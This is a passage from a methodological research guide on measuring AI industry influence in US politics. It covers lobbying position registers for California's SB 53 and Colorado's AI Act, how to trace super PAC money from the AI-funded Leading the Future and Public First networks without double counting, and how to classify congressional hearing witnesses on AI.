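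The supporters include AI safety organisations, unions, children's advocates, the California Democratic Party and a few small companies such as Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant. Neither list includes a leading AI developer, although eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reported that Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Staff verified the lists on September 9, the same week as the endorsement, which may explain the omission. A researcher who relied on the analysis alone would conclude that no frontier developer took a side.

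Organizations can also support a bill without supporting every part of it. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the University of California might host. The university is on the list of supporters, and it may have cared more about the cluster than about the safety rules.

### Conditional positions

Organisations in California often take the position "oppose unless amended", which means they oppose the current text and name the changes that would end their opposition. If a bill has ten supporters, six outright opponents and four organisations that oppose it unless amended, supporters make up 50% of the total when the four count as opponents and 63% when the researcher leaves them out. If the bill's author then makes all the changes the four asked for, they should move to neutral, but a list that staff have not updated will still show them as opponents.

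The opposition list for SB 53 may have been out of date. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that the bill had changed to address the opposition's concerns. Eight groups were still on the list four days after the last amendments. They may have had further objections, or they may not have sent a letter updating their position.

The best solution is to code conditional positions in their own category and record each requested change separately. This takes longer, but it produces the data needed to measure preference attainment. If a group asked for five changes and the final text contains three, a researcher can measure how far the bill moved towards the group's position. If a group opposed the bill outright, the researcher can measure only whether the bill died.

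### Counting organisations and counting blocs

The SB 53 lists have six supporters for every opponent. That ratio counts the University of California and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at its Berkeley campus, as separate supporters. It also counts the state labour federation and two individual unions separately, as well as "Safe AI Future" and "Secure Ai Future", which may be the same organisation. Counting each of these three groups as one supporter leaves 44.

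Grouping supporters by funder could reduce the number much further. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder, is listed under its own name, so the headcount includes it separately from any supporter it funds. Researchers can trace some of these links through the grants that foundations list in their annual tax returns, but 501(c)(4) organisations can usually keep their donors private.

If the tax returns showed that 15 of the 44 supporters got most of their money from one foundation, counting those 15 as one bloc would leave 30 supporters against 8 opponents, a ratio of just under four to one. But the opponents overlap too, since large technology companies often belong to several trade associations. If five of the eight associations had the same leading members, counting them as one bloc would make the ratio 30 to 4, which is higher than the original 44 to 8.

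Replacing trade associations with their member companies is just as defensible, because an association speaks for its members. Doing this for the eight associations could turn 8 opponents into a thousand or more. A researcher who groups only the advocates, or expands only the associations, can greatly change the ratio of supporters to opponents, so the same rule has to apply to both sides. Grouping advocates by funder also doesn't establish whether they acted independently, because a foundation may fund groups that already agreed with it.

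### Colorado's register for SB 24-205

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and insurance. The legislature introduced and passed it within a month, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reproduces the bill's lobbying register.

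The raw rows need cleaning before they can be counted, because FastDemocracy's copy repeats its last rows several times and the register gives a lobbying firm and each of its lobbyists separate rows. Removing the repeats, merging different spellings of a client's name, and excluding state departments and a lobbying firm that appears as a client leaves 86 clients. In their last recorded positions, 1 client was listed as supporting the bill, 9 as opposing it, 41 as amending it and 30 as monitoring it. The remaining 5 had lobbyists with conflicting positions. For example, Meta's in-house lobbyist was listed as amending the bill, while its outside firm was listed as monitoring it.

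The only supporter was the non-profit Consumer Reports. How lopsided the bill looks depends almost entirely on the treatment of "amending".

| Treatment of "amending" | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1 | 9 |
| Counted as opposition | 1 | 50 |
| Counted as support | 42 | 9 |

None of the three is right, because clients used the "amending" label for different aims. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado and the Colorado Bankers Association both registered as amending, and a Colorado General Assembly hearing summary shows that both testified to amend the bill. "Amending" is also vaguer than "oppose unless amended", since it does not show what the client will do if it doesn't get its changes.

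A researcher needs another document to find out what a client wanted. For example, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce all registered as amending SB 24-205. In December 2024, after the bill had become law, they jointly published *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*. They wanted to narrow the definition of algorithmic discrimination to violations of existing state and federal anti-discrimination law.

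The dates of registered positions matter as much as the positions themselves. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, registered as opposing the bill on April 12, switched to amending on May 4, the day a House committee changed the text, and was monitoring by May 6. By 2025 it was defending the law against industry's attempts to weaken it, in a joint brief with Consumer Reports and two other groups that IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* describes. A table that kept only the first position would group the federation with the US Chamber of Commerce.

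The federation's in-house lobbyist also left all three entries open until June 30, so a search for positions active on that date shows the federation opposing, amending and monitoring the bill at once. Using the entry with the latest start date usually solves this, but some start dates are wrong. One Amazon lobbyist's entry begins on March 1, more than five weeks before the bill existed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's opposition is listed as beginning on May 24, a week after the governor signed the bill.

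### The fight to rewrite the law

Groups with conflicting interests can also oppose the same bill. In April 2025 the Colorado Senate took up SB 25-318, which would have rewritten the state's AI Act, and a committee killed it a week later. The register, reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), lists both the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Plaintiff Employment Lawyers Association, which represents lawyers who sue employers, as opposing the bill. Both got the outcome they had registered for, but they probably didn't want the same law. The insurer Cigna was the only client registered in support.

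The number of rows in the same register is a poor measure of lobbying effort. IBM has eight rows, for two firms and six individual lobbyists, although it was only monitoring the bill. Bent County, a rural local government with the same lobbyists, also has eight, and Google has one. Lobbyists also spelled the name of the National Association of Theatre Owners four different ways.

Colorado's legislature reconsidered its AI law in a six-day special session in August 2025. *Axios Denver* analysed state records and found that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to shape the main bill. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* calls this a "lobbying tsunami". *The big winner of the special session* (Bzdek, 2025), a newspaper column that names big tech the winner, says the bill's sponsor "faced pushback from all those lobbyists". But the clients included large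 health care companies, and the count does not show how many lobbyists were pushing back and how many were only monitoring the bill.

In the 2026 regular session, a worker safety bill drew lobbyists from more than 200 companies and organisations, and nine other bills drew more than 100, according to an analysis by Axios (2026). The AI bill's total would have put it among the most lobbied bills of that session, though not at the top.

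The special session only delayed the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis then convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. The state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement.

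The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and applies the state's existing discrimination laws. It also removes the required impact assessments and risk management policies. Companies mainly have to tell people when automated technology plays a part in an important decision, and to offer corrections and human review if the decision goes against them. These changes are close to what the three business groups proposed in 2024, at least on discrimination. Polis signed the act on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

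The future of Colorado's AI law is uncertain, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The attorney general still has to write rules on its scope, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July suggesting that federal law may preempt even the narrower version.

Business groups counted the rewrite of Colorado's 2024 AI law among their big wins of the session, according to Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026). Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports that Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both the original law and its replacement, blamed technology companies' spending. He also described the new bill as a response to the Trump administration's approach to AI. The lobbying register cannot show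 how much each factor contributed.

The register for SB 26-189 also misses most of the negotiation, because it covers less than two weeks of a process that took more than six months. The working group published its draft in March, after meetings that were not fully public. Legislators introduced an almost identical bill on May 1, and it was law 13 days later. The ACLU of Colorado testified in support at the first hearing, according to a summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2026), but that doesn't necessarily mean it preferred the new law to the old one. Enforcement of the original law was suspended, so the ACLU's choice may have been between a weaker law and none.

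State agencies' positions are missing too. Their representatives must register, but their entries for SB 24-205 list the position as "n/a". A 2026 bill would have required agencies' and the governor's lobbyists to disclose bill numbers and positions, but the governor vetoed it on May 29, according to LegiScan's *Lobbyist Regulation* (2026).

### Why the states do not add up

Published counts of AI lobbying in the states mostly cover one state or one bill. The closest thing to a national source is *CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of interest groups' positions on bills on all subjects, compiled from the states that publish them. The journal accepted the article in July 2023, before the California and Colorado bills existed, so a researcher would have to extend the data to study them. The method is still useful because the supplement describes a procedure for merging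 variant spellings, abbreviations and misspellings of groups' names, although complete accuracy is extremely difficult, according to the supplement.

CHORUS grew out of work on climate bills in Rhode Island. Inside Climate News' *With States Leading on Climate Policy, New Tools Peer Into Lobbying* reports that the researchers had to build a different program for each state they added. Many states publish no positions on bills at all. OpenSecrets had similar trouble compiling the states' figures on lobbying spending.

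Software alone cannot make the records comparable, because the states define lobbying differently. An in-house employee in California generally becomes a lobbyist after spending a third of a month's paid time in direct contact with officials, while the federal 20% test also counts research and planning. Colorado's list of covered officials includes legislators and the legislature's research staff but does not mention legislators' personal aides. Federal law covers congressional aides, so a phone call to an aide could be a lobbying contact under federal rules but not under Colorado's.

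Reporting deadlines also differ. Colorado collects positions within 72 hours during a session, while California collects bill numbers every quarter. Colorado's 2026 session ended in May and California's 2025 session ran into September, so a total for a single quarter could cover one state's busiest period and another's months after adjournment.

A company that lobbies in ten states would be counted ten times in a sum of state client totals, unless the researcher matched its names across all ten registers. A safer approach is to select bills with similar contents from states that record positions, and report the clients on each side of each bill separately.

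## Tracing AI money in US elections

Federal election filings contain far more detail about money than lobbying reports do. They name donors and list what each committee spent for or against each candidate, but they do not record what the donors want from AI law. Two networks of committees provided most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws. Its main donors are OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First, whose biggest known donor is Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. Both networks move money between several committees, so adding up the committees' totals counts some of it more than once.

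### What committees have to report

Unlike a super PAC, an ordinary political action committee (PAC) can raise only limited contributions, but it can give limited sums to candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can pay for political advertising itself or give money to super PACs.

Super PACs file Form 3X with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law. Three of the form's schedules matter for tracing money.

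| Schedule | What it lists | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A: receipts | Donor, employer, date and amount | Counting a transfer from a linked committee as new money |
| B: disbursements | Payee, purpose, date and amount, including gifts to other committees | Treating every payment as election spending |
| E: independent expenditures | Payee, purpose, candidate, support or opposition, and amount | Adding up the running totals as well as the payments |

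A committee's disbursements can be much larger than its election spending. The FEC's table for 2025, *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026), lists Solidarity Victory PAC with $1.24 million in disbursements but only $205,624 in independent expenditures.

Committees on a quarterly schedule file reports on April 15, July 15 and October 15, and a year-end report on January 31. Others file monthly. Reports are also due 12 days before a general election and 30 days after it. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, filed its post-election *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) on December 3, covering October 15 to November 23. The AI networks' committees faced the same post-election deadline, and their reports will replace the pre-election figures for donors and cash.

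Independent expenditures become public much sooner. Groups must report spending of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours during the last 20 days before an election, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a tracker of FEC filings. Americans for Prosperity Action's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) was filed two days after a $262,500 payment to an Iowa firm for canvassing in the Alaska Senate race. The entry for that payment also gives a running total of $6.7 million for the race. A researcher who added up the running totals from several reports would count earlier payments more than once.

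Because of the different deadlines, the public often learns what a committee spent before it learns who funded it. Building the Future, a committee in the Leading the Future network, began running ads in mid-October. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's spending tracker, shows that the committee spent $2.5 million and raised nothing. It must have received money, but it did not have to report any receipts after October 14 until a month after the vote.

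### How the original donor disappears

A 501(c)(4) organisation generally need not name its donors, so a company can fund a super PAC through one without being named in the super PAC's filings. The company gives money to the organisation, which gives it to the super PAC, and the super PAC's Schedule A accurately lists the organisation as the donor. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes groups that spend on elections without disclosing their funding sources as "dark money" groups. The public knows that Anthropic funds Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) in the Public First network, because Anthropic announced its gifts.

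A shell company can also obscure who is behind a gift. Schedule A lists the company that made the gift, but if the company was created shortly beforehand, the entry may contain little more than a name and an address. The filing can identify the company's owners by attributing the gift to them. Leading the Future's first-quarter *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC on February 11, and two further entries attribute half of the gift to Andreessen and half to Horowitz.

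Companies can also obscure where the money went. The Intercept reported in October that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that the practice violates FEC disclosure rules. If a new company receives the money and then pays the people who make and place the ads, the filing names only the company. This would hide the final recipients but not the super PAC's donors.

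### From filings to original donors

Tracing starts with a list of every committee in the network. Schedule B shows which committees exchanged money, and a shared treasurer or address can point to others. FEC identification numbers are safer than names for tracking committees, because several AI committees have easily confused names. For example, Public First Action is a non-profit, and Public First PAC is a super PAC that it funds.

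The researcher then subtracts transfers between committees on the list, so that each dollar counts only once, when it enters the network. This leaves the money from original donors. Because committees pool their donations, nobody can trace a particular donor's money to a particular ad, so researchers usually divide a committee's spending among its donors in proportion to what they gave.

The last step is to match spending to races. The researcher uses Schedule E to record the candidate, the amount, whether the money supported or opposed the candidate, and whether it was for the primary or the general election.

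### Leading the Future

Koltai's (2026) Bellingcat investigation, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reports that the Leading the Future network received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, and that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million. Of this, $20 million went to Think Big, a super PAC aimed at Democratic voters, and $20 million went to American Mission, which focuses on Republicans.

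The $125 million is probably too high, because the attribution entries for Andreessen Horowitz are easy to count twice. The three lines for the February gift add up to $50 million, but the report's total for contributions in the quarter is $25 million. Citation Needed credits Andreessen and Horowitz with $25 million each over the whole cycle, and the Brockmans with $25 million together. If the founders' 2025 gifts also came through the firm, adding up every line would count the same $50 million twice, once for the firm and once for its founders, and the Brockmans' $25 million would bring the sum to exactly $125 million.

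The cash balances also support a lower figure. A committee that received $125 million and paid out $52 million would have about $73 million left, but Bot Mutiny reports that The Intercept found only $34 million in cash across the whole network. Receipts of about $75 million would leave $23 million in the lead committee, and its affiliates could plausibly have held the other $11 million.

The table below therefore starts from the $75.1 million that Citation Needed lists for the lead committee. It then adds the direct gifts that NOTUS, a news site covering Washington, reported from the affiliates' 2025 filings. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale Enterprises gave $250,000 to American Mission.

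| Committee | Total receipts | Transfers from Leading the Future | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.1 million | None | $75.1 million |
| Think Big | $20.5 million | $20 million | $0.5 million |
| American Mission | $20.25 million | $20 million | $0.25 million |
| Sum | $115.85 million | $40 million | $75.85 million |

Adding up the three committees' receipts would overstate the money raised by 53%. Using $125 million for the lead committee would bring the total to about $166 million, more than twice what the donors gave.

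Even a careful tracker can count transferred money twice. Citation Needed's combined total for the network, $80.8 million, includes $5.5 million for Think Big. NOTUS reported that $5 million of that amount came from Leading the Future. Subtracting the $5 million leaves $75.8 million, which matches the table.

Spending totals can also count the same money twice. The network made $37.6 million in independent expenditures, by Citation Needed's count. Adding Leading the Future's $52 million in disbursements would give almost $90 million, but $40 million of the $52 million was transferred to the committees that bought the ads. In the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future disbursed $13.4 million and made no independent expenditures. It gave $10 million to other committees, reported $3 million as "other disbursements" and spent the rest on running costs.

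Leading the Future paid out only about $12 million apart from the two large transfers, so its affiliates must have made a large part of the $30 million in payments that went through Delaware companies. Adding that $30 million to the $37.6 million would therefore probably count it twice.

The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) organisation that campaigns against stricter AI regulation. NOTUS reported that it received $5 million from Leading the Future in 2025, the same amount that Think Big and American Mission each received. But Leading the Future raised $50.3 million that year and began 2026 with $39.3 million, so it paid out only about $11 million, less than the $15 million needed for all three payments. The gift to Build American AI may have been a pledge or a later payment.

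Pledges need to be counted separately from the money reported in filings. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The group's 2025 filings show about half that amount.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Public First Action, which has received $40 million from Anthropic, funds three super PACs. Koltai found that the group gave $1 million to Public First PAC, $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. Public First PAC then passed most of its money to the other two.

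| Super PAC | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC | From other donors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First PAC | $1.0 million | None | At least $3.4 million | At least $4.4 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million | $4.0 million | Not reported | $19.4 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | $0.3 million | Not reported | $8.2 million |
| Sum | $24.3 million | $4.3 million | At least $3.4 million | At least $32.0 million |

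Public First PAC disbursed $4.4 million but got only $1 million from Public First Action, so the other $3.4 million must have come from other donors, unless the PAC ran up debts. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

Removing the $4.3 million in transfers between super PACs leaves $27.7 million in new money for the three committees. A sum that also included Anthropic's gifts would reach $72 million, because it would count much of the money twice, when it entered Public First Action and when it left. Known original donations to the whole network total $43.4 million, which is a minimum because Public First Action may have other donors.

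Sledge reports that Anthropic gave money to the non-profit on the condition that it not be used on elections, but does not say whether this condition applied to all of the company's gifts. The evidence suggests that it applied to the $20 million gift that Reuters reported in July 2026, which is the one Sledge cites. That would leave the other $20 million available for elections.

The amounts fit this reading. If the restriction covered the full $40 million, all $24.3 million that Public First Action gave to super PACs must have come from donors it has not named. If the restriction covered only the July gift, Anthropic could have supplied up to $20 million of the $24.3 million, and at least $4.3 million came from others. The July gift also came after the network's biggest election effort, in a June primary.

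A restriction on one gift has a limited effect. Suppose a non-profit plans to spend $20 million on elections and $20 million on other campaigning. If a donor gives it $20 million and bars election use, the non-profit can spend that gift on the other campaigning and its unrestricted money on elections. This meets the donor's condition, but the election budget is as large as it would have been without the restriction. Under Anthropic's own terms, up to $20 million of its money could legally have gone to super PACs, and its restricted gift may have freed other money for them.

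Traceable original donations to the two networks total about $119 million. Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups. Its total covers more groups than the two networks and may include pledges. It also measures donations, so it needs a label when it appears beside spending totals.

### Matching the money to races

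Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates there was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law. The general election attracted much less money, and only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

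The 5% figure depends on which races count as contested. It amounts to about $3 million of the at least $58 million the networks had spent by then. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, a Newsweek analysis (Rouhandeh, 2026), reported a day later that pro-AI groups had spent $4.5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Her seat was therefore probably safe in The Intercept's ratings, although a poll that week had the race tied. Counting it as contested would more than double the share.

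Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had attacked her as "Data Center Darline". Stan calls this the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race and puts the final spending at $4.8 million. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election and had just over $20 million left at the end.

Published estimates of spending on the Bores race differ because they include different groups. Stan reports more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him, a total of roughly $23 million. Fortune (2026) includes all the pro-safety AI super PACs and puts support for him at $19 million, which raises the total to $27 million.

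Each donor's share of the spending against Bores is fairly easy to estimate. By the end of March, Andreessen and Horowitz had provided about two-thirds of Leading the Future's money and the Brockmans about a third. If the $8.2 million that Citation Needed records against Bores is split in the same proportions, about $5.5 million came from Andreessen and Horowitz and $2.7 million from the Brockmans. This method does not work for the money that supported him because Public First Action does not publish a donor list, so Anthropic's share of the $15 million could be anything from nothing to nearly all of it.

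Totals for the whole cycle also need reconciling.

| Source | Period | Total spent | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Primaries | $50.7 million | The two main networks |
| Chenoweth | To mid-August | $55.5 million | AI-focused PACs in federal races |
| Rouhandeh | To late October | About $50 million | Pro-AI and AI-skeptic groups, apparently without the Bores race |
| Citation Needed | 2026 cycle | $37.6 million | The Leading the Future network only |
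| Stan | 2026 cycle | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |

The August figure comes from Chenoweth (2026), *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, which also reports that the PACs had raised $107 million by then. Rouhandeh's total is more recent but lower, apparently because it omits spending on the Bores race. It includes $18.5 million in pro-AI spending on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. These amounts almost match Citation Needed's figures for Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates, so they appear to exclude the $8.2 million spent against Bores. The analysis also lists $11 million spent by AI-skeptic groups in support of candidates, which is less than Public First spent on Bores alone. Adding about $23 million for his race gives $73 million, close to the final total.

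Spending records show which candidate a group wanted, but its ads often do not show why. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded both Think Big, which praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Super PACs funded by Public First Action also supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. Researchers cannot infer a group's AI position from its ads, and a candidate who wins after such a campaign does not have a mandate from voters on AI.

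### State races and Meta's committees

FEC data cover federal races only. The $79 million total therefore leaves out money that AI companies spent on state legislators.

Meta is the main example. In 2025 it set up committees to spend on state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which works across several states, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. These committees report their state spending to state agencies, so a search of FEC filings could make Meta look almost absent from AI election spending, even though it has put money into elections for the state offices that decide AI bills.

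The tracing procedure is the same for state elections, but the researcher has to repeat it in each state's database. A national committee may send money to a state committee, which creates the same double counting as in federal networks. Finding the original donor is easier when a committee has a single corporate sponsor. State spending should stay in a separate column because states have their own thresholds and deadlines. Where a state records lobbying positions on bills, a researcher can compare the legislators a company supported with the bills it opposed.

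### Why win rates do not measure influence

Groups that spend on elections often publish the share of their candidates who won. The AI networks closely follow the strategy of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, which reported backing winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes the high rate to backing candidates who were going to win anyway. By White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

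Fairshake would have won the 74 safe races even if its money had no effect. If the 18 competitive races were coin tosses, it would also have won about 9 of them, for a total of 83 of 92, or 90%. That is almost the same as the win rate it reported.

Success rates also depend on whether they count seats or dollars. White's *Election results*, an election-night tracker page, compares the money that crypto and AI groups spent in primaries with the outcomes. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of the dollars went to the winning side. Spending small sums on many safe candidates raises the first figure much more than the second. The tracker also uses race ratings to separate competitive races from safe ones, which is the minimum for a fair comparison.

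Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These combined figures are a poor measure of how AI groups did, because most of the money came from crypto. Fairshake's three losses in competitive general election races accounted for $58.6 million.

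A low win rate is also weak evidence that a group lacks influence, because the national result affects it heavily. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates how much of each group's general election spending backed winners. WinSenate, a Democratic group, had 100%, and the Republican SLF PAC had 3%. A good year for Democrats is a far more likely explanation for this gap than the skill of each group's strategists. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans, which lowered its win rate. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also links the Democrats' victories to voters' opposition to data centres, and AI groups' money may have made that opposition worse for the candidates they supported.

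The side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 two-candidate races that PaidForPolitics examined. This doesn't show that money wins elections, because donors prefer candidates who are likely to win.

The Bores race shows how a group can win an election without changing policy. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Bores, and he lost, so a count of wins and losses would show a success for it and a failure for Public First. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same AI safety bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fortune reports that he then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. The result therefore changed little on AI law for either group.

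The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is an ally of Bores, and about $15 million in supportive advertising is another good explanation for the rise.

Election money can also influence law without being spent. White argues that much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. The same could happen with AI. Suppose ten legislators plan to co-sponsor an AI bill, and two drop out because they have seen what happened to Bores. The networks spend nothing in those two races, so a database of independent expenditures doesn't record the change. A legislator who ignores the threat may attract millions of dollars in opposition,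 so spending can be highest where the threat failed.

Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election results support him on seats, but they don't show whether legislators changed their behaviour to avoid becoming a target. Studying that requires knowing how much money a network had available when legislators were deciding on a bill. Leading the Future's cash on hand, $51.1 million at the end of March 2026, is therefore more useful than its spending in any one race.

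## Analysing who testifies on AI before Congress

Records of congressional hearings show who got to testify and what positions they took, so a researcher can use them to work out how much of the testimony on AI comes from industry and whether legislators later repeated it.

### How committees choose witnesses

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You analysed 755,540 witnesses who testified to Congress between 1960 and 2018. They explain that committee staff identify potential witnesses and majority-party members can recommend others, but the chair has the final say. The minority party typically works informally with the majority to get its own witnesses onto the panel (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings Arranging Witnesses*). House rules also let the minority demand at least one day with witnesses of its choice, although the majority can then add another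 day of its own (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

Carr (2007) writes in a guide for the same service that most people accept an invitation to testify and that committees rarely issue subpoenas outside investigations. If a company is missing from a panel, the committee most likely didn't invite it, but committees don't publish the names of people who declined.

The purpose of a hearing also affects who testifies. Ban and colleagues found that committees invite more officials, academics and think tank experts when exploring an issue, and more trade associations, unions and membership groups when considering a specific bill. If Congress moves from general AI hearings to hearings on AI bills, trade associations' share of witnesses will probably rise even if they make no extra effort to be heard.

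As a baseline, corporations, trade associations and agricultural groups made up 17% of all witnesses in their data, or about 32% excluding government officials and judges. Business witnesses were more common before some committees, including Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the House's AI legislation.

### What the record holds

The House requires non-government witnesses to submit a CV and a "Truth in Testimony" disclosure form with their written statement. They must list any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing. They must also disclose whether they are a director or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. For a June 2025 hearing on AI in government, Linda Miller's *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) lists about $3.4 million from seven federal agencies. Miller co-founded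 Tracklight, and the form also names two other organisations.

The disclosure form doesn't ask about private funding, so a professor whose laboratory depends on a grant from Microsoft can complete it accurately without mentioning the company. Witnesses can also say they represent only themselves. Asad Ramzanali, a university policy director, entered "self" in the box for the entity represented (*Witness Disclosure Requirement*, 2025), and Daniel Gorfine, a chief executive, marked the same choice (*Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, 2025).

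Responsible Statecraft's *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress* reports that 90 of 137 think tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee since 2021 testified in a personal capacity, and that the Senate requires no disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosures can differ even among witnesses from the same organisation. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* examined 21 appearances by experts from one think tank and found that 14 reported no relevant foreign funding, six reported some, and one form was missing.

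Hearing transcripts contain the questions, the answers and documents that members submit for the record. The U.S. House transcript of a May 2025 hearing on AI regulation includes letters from Engine Advocacy, which represents startups, and from local business groups in Colorado. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) also lists a letter from Public Citizen. None of these groups testified at the hearing. Researchers should record such letters separately from testimony, because a group needs only one sympathetic member to get a letter into the record.

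Private contact with lawmakers leaves much less evidence than public testimony. OpenAI's Sam Altman had a friendly Senate hearing in 2023, and Sarah Myers West, in the AI Now Institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*, linked its tone to a private dinner he had held with lawmakers. Committees also hold informal events, such as the AI roundtable a House subcommittee held in April 2026 instead of a formal hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026).

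### Building the list of hearings

The first step is to list every hearing on AI in the chosen period, across all committees. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025) covers four held in one week of September 2025. FABBS's *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026) describes two House hearings held on the same day in January 2026, one on AI in education and work and the other on the White House's AI plan. A researcher who looked only at committees that oversee technology would miss the hearing on education and work.

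Searching for AI hearings by title requires several terms, because some titles don't include "artificial intelligence". One example is the September 2025 Senate hearing recorded in POPVOX's *AI've Got a Plan*. Its only witness was Michael Kratsios, a White House official. Including the hearing lowers industry's share of all witnesses but not its share of witnesses from outside government, so it helps to publish both figures.

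*CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 32,697 congressional hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them. Each record includes the title, date, committee, witnesses and any bill numbers. The team standardised committee names, which government records spell inconsistently, and identified subcommittees for 17,507 hearings. Almost half the hearings still have no identified subcommittee, which matters because subcommittees hold many AI hearings.

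*CoCoHD* ends too early to cover most AI hearings, and its coverage of 2023 is incomplete because transcripts can take months or years to appear. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset with 69,149 witnesses, uses transcripts available in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to its documentation, official metadata also sometimes omits witnesses. Both datasets are better suited to measuring what was normal before the AI boom. The *CoCoHD* code is public, so a researcher can collect newer transcripts in the same way.

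There seems to be no published count of AI hearing witnesses by affiliation for 2025 or 2026. POPVOX's *Explorers*, a set of searchable House and Senate records, is a starting point for building one. Its Senate witness data come from published transcripts, so the newest Senate hearings may be missing.

### Leach's six hearings

The most detailed study of AI testimony is Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, which covers six "Oversight of AI" hearings held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and produced 15 hours of recordings. Leach classified each witness by affiliation, then coded passages of testimony, most about three lines long, and grouped them into themes.

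Leach's statement that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" depends on what counts as representing it. The table below classifies the affiliations listed in the study's appendix under several definitions.

| Who counts as industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
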